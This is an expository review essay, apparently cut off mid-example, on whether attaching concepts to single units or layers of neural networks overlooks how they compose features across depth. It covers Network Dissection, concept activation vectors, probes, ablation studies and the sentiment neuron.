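# Whether linking concepts to single units or layers misses how deep networks build their answers across depth

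## How concepts are attached to units and layers, and what critics say is lost

Interpretability researchers try to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, often by attaching a human concept to one part of a network. Some have reported single units that detect table lamps or bicycle wheels, and others have located grammar in particular layers of language models. Critics object that these labels leave out how a network builds later concepts from earlier ones, and some argue that the labels also misrepresent the computation.

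### Units, layers and activations

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations, arranged in layers. Each layer consists of units, and for a given input each unit puts out a number, its *activation*. The units of the first layer work on the raw data, such as the pixel values of an image. Every later layer works on the output of earlier ones. In the plainest design, the activation of unit $n$ in layer $l$ is

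$$a_n^l = g\Big(\sum_m w_{nm}^l \, a_m^{l-1}\Big)$$

Here $w_{nm}^l$ is the weight on the connection from unit $m$ of the previous layer, and $g$ is a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The earlier unit excites the later one if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's errors are small, without anyone deciding in advance what any unit in the middle layers will respond to.

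Many image classifiers use convolutional layers. A unit in such a layer (also called a channel) applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. Its output is therefore an *activation map*, a grid of numbers that shows where the unit responded and how strongly.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced how later features arise from earlier ones in InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its early layers has units that respond to curves at a particular angle. These units draw mainly on line detectors and cruder curve detectors in the layers before. The weights from a crude curve unit to a finer one of the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, with the strong positive weights lying along the shape of the curve. The next layer uses the finer curve units to detect circles, spirals and other complex shapes, and later layers combine eyes, snout, fur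 and tongue into a dog's head. Composition across depth is this building of later features from earlier ones, through to the output.

People often call the result a hierarchy, but the word has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A hierarchy can be taxonomic, as when a dog is a kind of animal, or compositional, as when a car has wheels. The dispute about concept labels concerns composition. A network could tell a hundred breeds of dog apart without any unit for animals in general, and this wouldn't show whether it represents dogs by combining parts such as snouts. Describing features in later layers as "more abstract" adds to the confusion, because "animal" is more abstract than "dog" in a different sense from the one in which "car" is more abstract than "wheel".

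### Three ways to attach a concept

The most literal way to label a unit is to check where in an image it responds. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, did this with a large image collection that carries labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, most of them pixel by pixel. They ran every image through the network and recorded the activation map of each unit $k$. For each unit they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions. They then enlarged the map to the size of the image and kept the region above the threshold. Call that region $M_k(x)$ for image $x$, and call the pixels that carry the label for concept $c$ in the same image $L_c(x)$. The score is the intersection of the two regions divided by their union, summed over the images:

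$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels in total, cars cover 3,000, and 400 pixels belong to both. The union is 1,000 + 3,000 − 400 = 3,600 pixels, so the score is 400/3,600, or about 0.11. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if it scores above 0.04, so this one is a car detector, although 600 of its 1,000 pixels lie outside any car. If wheels cover 600 pixels and 100 of those fall within the unit's regions, the score for wheels is 100/1,500, or about 0.07, which is also above the threshold. Only the best-scoring concept becomes the label, so the label doesn't record the unit's overlap with wheels.

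The cut-off is low, since a unit whose regions are as large as the concept's own passes with an overlap of about 8 percent. In defence of the method, Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off did not change how networks ranked against each other, and they checked the labels against human judgement. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels on units that people could interpret, compared with 91 percent of labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 percent, because the collection had too few words for simple patterns. The labels are therefore weakest in the early layers, where any account of composition has to start.

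In another experiment, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a blend of the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent, which is good evidence that concepts line up with single units far more than chance would produce. But the layers that follow can undo the rotation exactly, so a network with the blended units classifies just as well as before. The score measures how well a unit matches a concept, not what the network does with the unit. Bau and colleagues explicitly treated interpretability and discriminative power as separate quantities.

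A concept need not sit in one unit, and the *concept activation vector* (CAV) allows for this. To find the CAV for stripes, as Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, feeds both to the network, and records the activations of one layer $l$. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets. The CAV, written $v_C^l$, is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the stripes. The sensitivity of a class $k$, say zebra, to the concept $C$ on an image $x$ is

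$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l$$

In this formula, $f_l(x)$ stands for the activations at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ for everything the network does between that layer and its score for zebra. The product gives the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move slightly towards "striped". The TCAV score for a class is the share of its images with a positive sensitivity. If 80 of 100 zebra photographs have positive values, the score is 0.8, regardless of the size of those values. A random set of pictures also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

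The gradient in this formula passes through every layer from $l$ to the output, but the result is a single number that doesn't show what each layer contributes. Two networks that use stripes to recognize zebras through quite different steps can therefore get the same number.

The last of the three procedures attaches concepts to whole layers. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to read a property off a layer's activations while the network itself stays fixed. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear one at each layer $k$,

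$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

where $h_k$ is the vector of activations, $W$ and $b$ are the probe's own parameters, and the softmax function turns the result into a probability for each class. They compared their probes to thermometers placed along the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe's error in naming the object fell from 94 percent near the start to 31 percent near the end. This cannot mean that later layers hold more information about the image. A layer that computes its output from the layer before has no other source to draw on. What changes is how easily a simple classifier can get the information out.

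For language models, the property is usually linguistic. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a network that rates the sentiment of a text, with a probe that tries to predict each word's part of speech from one of the network's layers. Researchers run such probes on every layer, find where a property is easiest to read, and conclude, for example, that "syntax sits in layer 4". But the accuracy depends on the probe as well as the network. One check that Belinkov reviews is to train the same probe on randomly reassigned labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. A powerful probe may do well on both tasks, which suggests that it has memorised its training words and found little in the layer.

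### Ablation, paths, circuits and superposition

All these kinds of labels come from observing a network as it runs. To find out whether a unit matters, researchers often use *ablation*, which means setting the unit's activation to zero or to its average value and seeing what changes in the output.

A *path* is a chain of units, one per layer, that runs from the input to the output. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) studies a network with 784 inputs and twelve layers of 128 units. This network is tiny by current standards, but it contains about $10^{28}$ paths. The *contribution* of a unit or a path is the share of the output attributable to it, taking into account both how active it is and how it affects what follows. A very active unit can contribute almost nothing if the later layers barely respond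 to it. A *circuit* is a set of units or features, together with the weighted connections between them, that carries out some behaviour. It is larger than a path but smaller than the whole network. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it matches the computation the network performs.

*Superposition* makes unit labels unreliable for a separate reason. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks that represent more features than they have dimensions by giving features overlapping directions. When there are more features than units, each feature cannot have its own unit, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, so some units must serve several features. InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found nothing that the three have in common. A label that names only one of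 them is wrong about the unit, but this mistake has nothing to do with depth, since it would also arise in a network with a single hidden layer.

### The charge

Critics of concept labels make different complaints. Wang, Cui and Wang (2020), in *CHAIN*, fault Network Dissection for pairing one unit with one concept, when a network may represent a concept by a combination of units. This complaint is about width, and Bau and colleagues had already conceded it. They wrote that concepts often align with several units together, but chose to measure how closely single units match anyway.

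Wang and colleagues also criticise Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which splits the evidence for a class into evidence for various concepts. It takes both the class and the concepts from the last convolutional layer. They argue that colours and textures belong with earlier layers and objects with later ones, so a decomposition within one layer cannot show how the network got from colours to a scene. Their own method, CHAIN, traces a decision backwards through five layers.

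Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) write in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* that existing methods could extract concepts from a layer and estimate their influence on the final output, but could not quantify how much a concept in one layer influences a concept in another. Their criticism is aimed at methods that discover concepts without a prepared list, such as ACE and CRAFT. CRAFT does search earlier layers for sub-concepts, but it assigns no weight to the links. VCC adds these weights in a graph of connected concepts. The gap they describe is real, but it is not evidence that existing concept labels were false.

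Liu and colleagues make the most general version of this criticism. They distinguish two directions of explanation. One describes a stage of the network, through the features it represents or the units in it that matter. The other explains how the stages compose to drive the output. Applying a stage-by-stage method to every layer produces more descriptions but does not explain how the layers compose. In their view, measuring the links between neighbouring layers is not enough either, because effects can combine or cancel along longer chains. They propose measuring the contributions of whole paths. Their criticism also covers many circuit methods, which other researchers offer as a remedy for single-unit labels, because these methods find important units first and connect them afterwards.

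These critics all assume that there is composition to be explained, but the philosopher Eamon Duede is more doubtful. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), he separates two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, a pattern of activation represents something if it has identifiable effects on what the system does, and he thinks it trivially true that networks contain such representations. In the relational sense, a model or a part of it stands for something in the world, as a variable in a regression may stand for height. Duede accepts that a network as a whole represents its subject in the relational sense, though only in a highly idealised way, and that its input and output layers do too. But he finds no good reason to believe that the units and layers in between stand for individual aspects of that subject.

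Duede argues that composing functions is different from composing meanings. A network applies a series of functions, each to the result of the one before, starting with the input. Each layer therefore transforms the previous layer and at most represents that layer, just as a photograph of a painting of an orchard represents the painting. Information about the orchard may survive the copying, but Duede notes that tiny, invisible changes to an image can lead a classifier to a confident and absurd answer, which suggests that networks may not preserve such information. He applies the point to a study of a network that predicts a chemical property of materials. The researchers found that the first layer grouped the elements by their place in the periodic table while later layers tracked interactions between them, and concluded that the network had learned domain knowledge. Duede objects that they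 had assumed, rather than shown, that the layers represent these things.

Duede's doubt affects the dispute over labels less than it may seem to. The empirical evidence for composition that he attacks consists largely of saliency maps, pictures that highlight the regions on which an output depends, and these do fit many explanations equally well. There is stronger evidence for the curve detectors. Olah and colleagues used their understanding of how InceptionV1 builds these units to set all the weights by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. This supports composition in the functional sense, which is the sense the critics need. Duede's doubt does block the further inference from "the wheel unit feeds the car unit" to "the network knows that cars have wheels".

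### The modest claim and the strong claim

The modest version of the criticism is that concept labels leave out how networks build concepts from one another across layers. The strong version is that the labels lead people to make false predictions about what the network does.

Correct concept labels for individual units do not determine how a network combines those units. For example, two networks could each have a unit for wheels, a unit for frames and, in a later layer, a unit for bicycles. In the first network, the bicycle unit adds up the wheel and frame units. In the second, it relies on the frame unit alone, and the wheel unit feeds only a unit for carts. Because bicycles in ordinary photographs have both wheels and frames, the three units could receive the same labels in both networks. But if a hedge hides a bicycle's wheels, the bicycle unit in the first network responds less, while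 the one in the second does not change.

A real case in which a unit's or layer's label is correct but does not determine some fact about the connections would support the modest claim. That claim is close to trivial on its own, since every description leaves something out. It becomes interesting when the missing fact determines how the network behaves on inputs that somebody cares about.

The strong claim requires more evidence. A label alone predicts very little. Someone who learns that the second network has a wheel detector and concludes that hiding the wheels will lower its bicycle score is also assuming that the network uses the detector to recognise bicycles. The false prediction follows from the label and this assumption together. A fair test therefore has to state both beforehand, then change something in the network or the input. The result supports the strong claim only if the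 prediction fails and the failure can be traced to composition across depth. The prediction could fail even in a very shallow network if the wheel unit also responded to cat faces, or if a probe had memorised its training data. Correct predictions from labels are evidence against the strong claim but not against the modest one.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out principles for judging when an observation supports a claim about mechanism. Two are general cautions that results depend on how one measures and that the choice to explain a behaviour by neurons, features or circuits is itself a hypothesis to test. Another is to check which parts of an explanation still hold when conditions change, for instance after retraining the network. The remaining principles concern the gaps between observation and claim that matter most for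 concept labels.

One gap is between the information a network contains and the information it uses. Belinkov recounts an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the models' activations. An overlap score or a probe therefore shows only that information is present. The CAV's sensitivity gives partial evidence of use because it measures how the output responds, but only to small changes along a direction that the analyst picked.

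Ablation can show that the output depends on a unit, but this causal relevance does not establish the unit's causal role. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with songbirds. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's singing breaks down at once. When they destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream circuits, so the loss of song did not show that the region's function was to produce it. To establish a part's role, researchers have to say what operation it performs and work out which later quantities should change as a result and which should stay the same.

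Even a full list of roles does not show how the parts depend on one another, which Hu and colleagues call the organisation of the mechanism. Their example is a region of the mouse brain where neurons in both hemispheres become active before a planned movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the interruption, but when they silenced both, activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Either hemisphere can evidently hold the plan and restore it in the other. Labelling each hemisphere "prepares the movement" would have been correct but would not have revealed this arrangement.

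## Object detectors and a sentiment neuron: what happens when labelled units are removed

If a unit detects beds, a network that loses the unit should have trouble recognising bedrooms. Researchers have tested such predictions by removing units from image classifiers and language models. Their results at first seemed contradictory, largely because the researchers measured the damage in different ways.

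### The concepts that match single units

Bau and colleagues applied Network Dissection, their procedure for matching units to concepts by overlap, to every convolutional layer of AlexNet. Colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more detectors of objects and parts appeared in the fifth and final layer. Raters also agreed with another person's description of a unit more often in the final layer (194 of 256 units, or 76 percent) than in the first (57 of 96, or 59 percent).

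This progression runs across the layers of the trained network, not over training. Units in the last convolutional layer did not start as texture detectors and later become object detectors. Deeper architectures had a larger number of distinct detectors than shallower ones, and networks that classify scenes had more than networks that classify objects. A scene contains several objects, so detecting them may help a network classify the scene.

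In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) count the concepts matched by units in VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. A segmentation model, rather than human annotators, marked where each of 1,825 concepts appears. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 93 different concepts: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, units matched only 28 objects but slightly more parts, 25. One would expect this pattern if the network assembled objects from parts, but the counts alone can't establish that it does.

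Some of these detectors are quite good. Unit 150 responds to aeroplanes, even though the network was trained only on scene labels such as "airfield" and "runway". Its overlap score is 9.0 percent, but a threshold on its strongest activation separated airliners and warplanes from other objects in a different image collection with 85.6 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The random rotation of AlexNet's units showed that the matches depend on looking at single units rather than blends of them. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations and found fewer matches as the rotation grew. Since none of these rotations has to affect accuracy, a match doesn't show whether the network's performance depends on the unit.

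### Deleting class-selective units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the most specialised units are also the most important. They measured how far a unit specialises in one class with the index

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average on all other classes. A unit that responds to a single class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0. They then set one unit at a time to zero, without retraining the network, and recorded how much its error on test images rose.

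In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was 0.095, which is close to none. In an eleven-layer network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so deleting more selective units tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, which has a thousand object classes, deleting highly selective units did no more harm than deleting others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods based on studying highly selective single units "may be misleading".

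However, the experiment measured selectivity for classes, and most concept labels don't name classes. A good wheel detector responds to cars, bicycles and carts, so its class selectivity may be low even though "wheel" describes it accurately. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features and that their results may not apply to it.

The index is also open to criticism because it uses only averages. Suppose a unit has an activation of 20 on half the images of dogs, 0 on the other half, and 1 on all images without dogs. Its average for dogs is 10, so its selectivity is (10 − 1)/(10 + 1), or about 0.82, even though it does not respond to half the dog images. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) contrasts such measures with a much stricter standard from earlier work on models of human memory, where every member of a category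 had to activate the unit more than any non-member. Because studies have used different measures, their claims about "selective" units are hard to compare.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the problem lay mainly in how Morcos and colleagues had measured importance. They deleted a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet that distinguishes 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Each class makes up 1/365 of the test images, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Deleting a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half the units in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on some class by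 over 10 points when deleted individually.

Zhou and colleagues also found that removing a more selective unit does less damage to overall accuracy. But it does more damage to the class that the removal hurts most. A unit's overlap with a concept also predicted this worst loss, though less strongly than its class selectivity did. They suggest that a unit for a concept spreads its contribution over many classes.

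They also tested whether labels can predict which class is harmed most when a unit is removed. They trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting weights, then used the units of three copies to fit a simple classifier that predicts this class from a unit's overlap scores with all 1,198 concepts. On the units of the other two copies, it was right 38.67 percent of the time, compared with 0.27 percent for guessing evenly among 365 classes. This is good evidence that concept matches carry information about how a network uses its units. But the classifier was still wrong in most cases, even though it used far more information than a single label records.

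Zhou and colleagues checked whether these large losses came partly from picking out the worst result, since some class will always do badly by chance. When they deleted random blends of units instead, the worst losses were smaller. They also deleted units in sequence, choosing at each step the one whose removal hurt a given class most. Ten such deletions lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while deleting random units made little difference.

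### Small groups of units for each class

Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment on VGG-16 in 2020. As a further safeguard, they ranked the units by their importance to a class on the training images and measured the damage on separate images. They tested how well the network could tell each class from all the others, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
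|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty of the 512 units are therefore almost enough to recognise ski resorts, and without them the network can barely recognise them at all. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced average accuracy to 53.0 percent, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percent.

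The four most important units for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues chose these units because removing them did the most damage to the network's recognition of ski resorts. They didn't use the labels to choose them, so the labels' close fit with the class counts in their favour. The labels also help to explain some of the network's mistakes. When the researchers invisibly altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network took it for a bedroom, activity fell in these four units and rose in units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 altered images, the units that changed most were those important to the original class or the false one.

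This experiment doesn't show how the network uses the snow and mountain units. Three more layers lie between them and the answer. Those layers could add up the evidence from the four units or require snow and mountains to appear together, and the table could look the same either way.

In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle studied networks that learn from images without category labels. They used tests from brain research to find groups of units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words. Deleting each whole group impaired the recognition of different categories. According to the Kempner Institute's *Contrastive Learning Explains the Emergence and Function of Visual Category Selectivity*, they scored the damage by averaging the loss over the ten categories that each deletion hurt most. Choosing the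 most affected categories makes some loss almost inevitable, so the differences in which categories were affected are more telling than the average loss.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) adds the reverse experiment. When the researchers raised activity in a region selective for one category, the model became more likely to report that category whatever the image showed. They conclude that such regions are both necessary and sufficient for perceiving a category. Each region contains many units, so this conclusion would not justify the same claim about any single unit.

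A network unit labelled with a term from brain research does not always behave like the corresponding brain region. Dipani and Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, found category-selective units in every trained network among 35 models and compared them with the matching regions of the human brain on 515 images. A region's average responses correlated at 0.71 between people, but only at 0.56 between models and people. For example, the human face region responds about equally to human and animal faces, but the networks' face units did not reproduce this. Dipani and Murty also removed units, but they measured how well the rest of the model could predict brain responses, so their experiment does not show how much the network itself relies on those units. Hu and colleagues, however, cite work by the same two researchers as evidence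 that selectivity poorly predicts importance for a task.

### Training networks to be less selective

Morcos and Zhou may disagree partly because they chose different networks. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training, in nearly all their convolutional networks, and they found that it makes units less class-selective. Zhou and colleagues' basic AlexNet did not use it, and when they added it, single units carried less information about particular classes.

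Another training technique, dropout, switches off a random share of units at each step. Applying it to half the units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer greatly reduced the worst loss from deleting any one of them, but deletions in the previous layer became more damaging to single classes. A training choice can thus move class-specific information from one layer to another while the task stays the same.

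Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed class selectivity directly by adding a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises it. In ResNet20, a classifier for ten kinds of small photograph, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy. Reducing it almost to zero lowered accuracy by about 2 percent. In ResNet18, which they trained on a harder dataset, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 percent. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy in every network they tried.

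A network can therefore classify well without class-selective units, but an ordinary network may still depend on the ones it has. The bed unit mattered to AlexNet even if another network could have recognised bedrooms without one. Leavitt and Morcos give a good reason not to assume that networks generally work through selective units, but their result does not contradict the deletion experiments of Zhou and colleagues.

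### The sentiment neuron

The best-known labelled unit in a language model comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network to read Amazon product reviews one character at a time and predict the next character. They gave it no sentiment labels, yet the value of one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.3 percent of a standard set of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.9 percent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

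Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether the network keeps sentiment in a single unit, the sentiment neuron, by removing it and training a classifier on the others. Accuracy hardly changed, and in some cases it rose. A classifier that used 100 random units also did better than the sentiment neuron alone.

These results are compatible, because one unit can be nearly sufficient for reading off sentiment without being necessary if other groups of units also carry the information. The label "sentiment" is still correct, but it is wrong to assume that no other unit carries sentiment. Both experiments also rely on a separate classifier, so they show where the information is available but not whether the network uses it to predict text. Radford and colleagues have better evidence that it does. When they held the unit at a positive or negative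 value while the network generated text, it wrote correspondingly favourable or unfavourable reviews.

Such redundancy also appears in newer language models. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) examines a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the", from content words. Removing its output changed the model's next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a unit of prediction error. The paper attributes this to the many units that carry the same feature and recommends removing the feature's whole direction in activation space, which eliminates the feature from all of them at once. On this view, a labelled unit reliably shows that the network is using a feature, but the output should not be attributed to that unit alone. Later layers can also compensate for a missing unit, which is a separate process from redundancy within a layer.

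### A BERT neuron with more than one apparent meaning

The labels in these cases at least described fairly well when each unit is active, but some labels don't do even that. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neurons in BERT, a widely used language model. They used the common method of running a large collection of sentences through the model, picking a neuron in the final layer and reading the sentences that activated it most. These sentences seemed to share a clear theme, but when they used a different collection of text, the same neuron seemed to respond to something else.

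They attribute this illusion partly to the collections, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. A neuron that responds to a complicated mixture can therefore look simple in any one of them. For example, a neuron that responds to both questions and place names would look like a place-name detector in a collection without questions. The other cause is the geometry of BERT's activation space, where some directions track a concept throughout the space and others track it only in one region or within one collection.

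Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every proposed label on several collections of text. Linear combinations of neuron activations can produce the same illusion as single neurons. A label that comes from only one collection can therefore lead to false predictions about other text, even if the analyst assumes nothing about later layers.

### Testing the labels themselves

Two studies from 2025 examine how researchers decide whether a label is good. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether 18 existing measures score the right concept higher than one that is too narrow or too broad. They illustrate this with a unit that responds to the three pets among pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

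| Proposed label | Share of active pictures that fit the label | Share of pictures fitting the label that activate the unit | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The share of pictures activating the unit that fit the label is the same for "pet" and "animal". The share of pictures fitting the label that activate the unit is the same for "pet", "dog" and "cat". Only the overlap score identifies "pet" as the right label.

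Their two sanity checks apply the same idea to real units. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow, and the extra-labels test makes it too broad. A measure passes a test only if its score falls. Of the 18 measures, five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, the F1-score and the overlap score that Network Dissection uses. Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing as a minimum requirement, not proof that a measure is reliable.

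One of the most popular measures that failed is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most and ask whether a label fits them. This measures only the share of these inputs that fit the label, so a label that is much too broad can get a perfect score. In the human ratings that supported Network Dissection, raters likewise saw only the image regions that activated each unit most. Their agreement shows that the labels suit the units' strongest responses, but they might also have accepted "animal" for a unit that detects pets.

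Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how far a label depends on the particular images used to find it. They describe labelling as machine learning in reverse. Training looks for a network that matches human labels, while labelling looks for a human concept that matches a unit. Both judge the match on a limited sample, so a concept may come out on top by luck. If analysts choose among $|C|$ concepts on the basis of $n$ random images, and score each concept by how often it agrees with the unit, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every measured score lies within

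$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. The true score of the chosen concept is then at most $2r$ below that of the best one. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$, $r$ is about 0.02, which is reassuring.

Other measures have weaker guarantees. AUROC, a popular one, is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. For AUROC, the formula replaces $n$ with $\rho(1-\rho)n$, where $\rho$ is the share of images that contain the concept. If only one image in a thousand contains it, $r$ rises to about 0.73 in the same example. This guarantee is nearly useless, since AUROC only runs from 0 to 1. The actual error may be much smaller, because these are worst-case limits, but fine-grained labels need far more data than common ones.

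Simple agreement needs the least data, but it is not among the five measures that pass the sanity checks, because it can be very stable and still reward bad labels. For example, if a unit is active on 5 percent of images, a label that never applies agrees with it 95 percent of the time.

Yan and colleagues suggest reporting how uncertain a neuron's label is. Their method draws many random samples from the image collection, finds the best label on each, and reports a set of candidate concepts that contains the true one with a stated probability. They warn of a medical classifier in which a neuron labelled "lung opacity" responds to markings specific to one hospital. This mislabelling could mislead a doctor, and better sampling would catch it only if the collection included images from other hospitals.

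Both studies define a good explanation by how well it predicts a unit's activation from the input, not by how later layers use that activation.

### Which failures depend on depth

A simple network with one hidden layer helps to separate the causes of these failures. Its score for a class is a weighted sum of its units' activations,

$$s = \sum_n v_n a_n$$

so deleting unit $n$ lowers the score by exactly $v_n a_n$, whatever the other units are doing. An accurate label for the unit, together with the weight $v_n$, is enough to predict the effect on the score.

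Most of the failures above could occur in this network. An average over 365 classes would hide a large loss in one of them. If ten units carried sentiment, deleting one would lower the score a little but rarely change the decision. Narrow collections of text would make a complicated unit look simple, and a poor measure would favour labels that are too broad. These are real weaknesses of unit labels, but they come from sampling, measurement and the spread of information across a layer, so they don't support the claim that labels fail because they ignore composition across depth.

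Depth seems to matter in the results of Morcos and colleagues. When they analysed each layer separately, nearly all of the negative correlation between selectivity and importance came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. Deleting units in the early layers also did the most damage, although those units were the least class-selective. This is probably because a detector of edges or simple shapes contributes to later features for many classes, so it can be very important without being selective for any one class. Judging such a unit by how well it separates the final classes ignores the later features that the network builds from it.

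A clearer case comes from the 2020 study, in which Bau and colleagues labelled units in a network that generates images of churches and their surroundings through 15 convolutional layers. Removing the 20 units in the fourth layer that best matched trees reduced the area of trees by 53.3 percent across 10,000 images. Other objects stayed the same, and parts of buildings appeared where trees had stood in front of them. One would expect this result from the labels, except that some trees remained.

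They then set 20 door units in the same layer to a high activation at different places in the image. On a building, and especially over a window, a door appeared in a size and style that suited its surroundings. On a tree or in the sky, almost no doors appeared, although someone relying on the label would expect them. In a network with one hidden layer, raising a unit's activation would add the same pattern everywhere. The generator must therefore combine the door units with information about their surroundings in some later step, which the label leaves out. Bau and colleagues did not trace which later layers suppress the misplaced doors. Their experiment supports a limited version of the strong claim, since a correct label misleads only someone who assumes that the unit's effect is the same in every context.

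*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports another failed prediction, this time in a vision transformer. When the researchers removed combinations of units that were active for a class, deletions in the deeper half of the network hurt other classes more than that class, because the most active features there lowered the output for that class. When they chose combinations by their contribution to the output, the deletions mainly hurt the intended class. A unit in a shallow network can also lower the output for the class that activates it, but there the sign of a single weight, $v_n$, shows this, whereas in a deep network the effect depends on every layer between the unit and the output.

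Labels should therefore predict effects most reliably where few layers remain. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) tests this in a language-model-style network that solves Sudoku puzzles. Some neurons in its final layer have labels that name a cell in which only one digit is possible. On 1,000 boards with two such cells, the researchers set the neurons for one cell to their average value. The correct digit's score fell by 11.4 in that cell and rose by only 0.66 in the other, so the labels predicted which answer would suffer. But the labels do not explain how the network found the correct digit, because the middle layers had already ranked it first and the final neurons only made the network commit to it.

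## The car detector in InceptionV1: a correct label that leaves out the computation

A unit about halfway through InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors, responds to cars. Olah and colleagues examined both the images that activate this unit and the weights that feed into it, so we can compare its label with the computation behind it.

### Windows above, wheels below

The car detector is a unit in layer mixed4c. Its main inputs are units in the previous layer that detect windows, car bodies and wheels, and each connection is a grid with one weight for every relative position. Olah and colleagues found that windows excite the car unit when they are at the top of its field of view and inhibit it when they are at the bottom. Wheels have the opposite effect.

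A small invented example shows what such weights do. Suppose the car unit sees a grid of three rows and three columns and has these weights:

$$W_{\text{window}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&0&0\\-1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix} \qquad W_{\text{wheel}} = \begin{pmatrix}-1&-1&-1\\0&0&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

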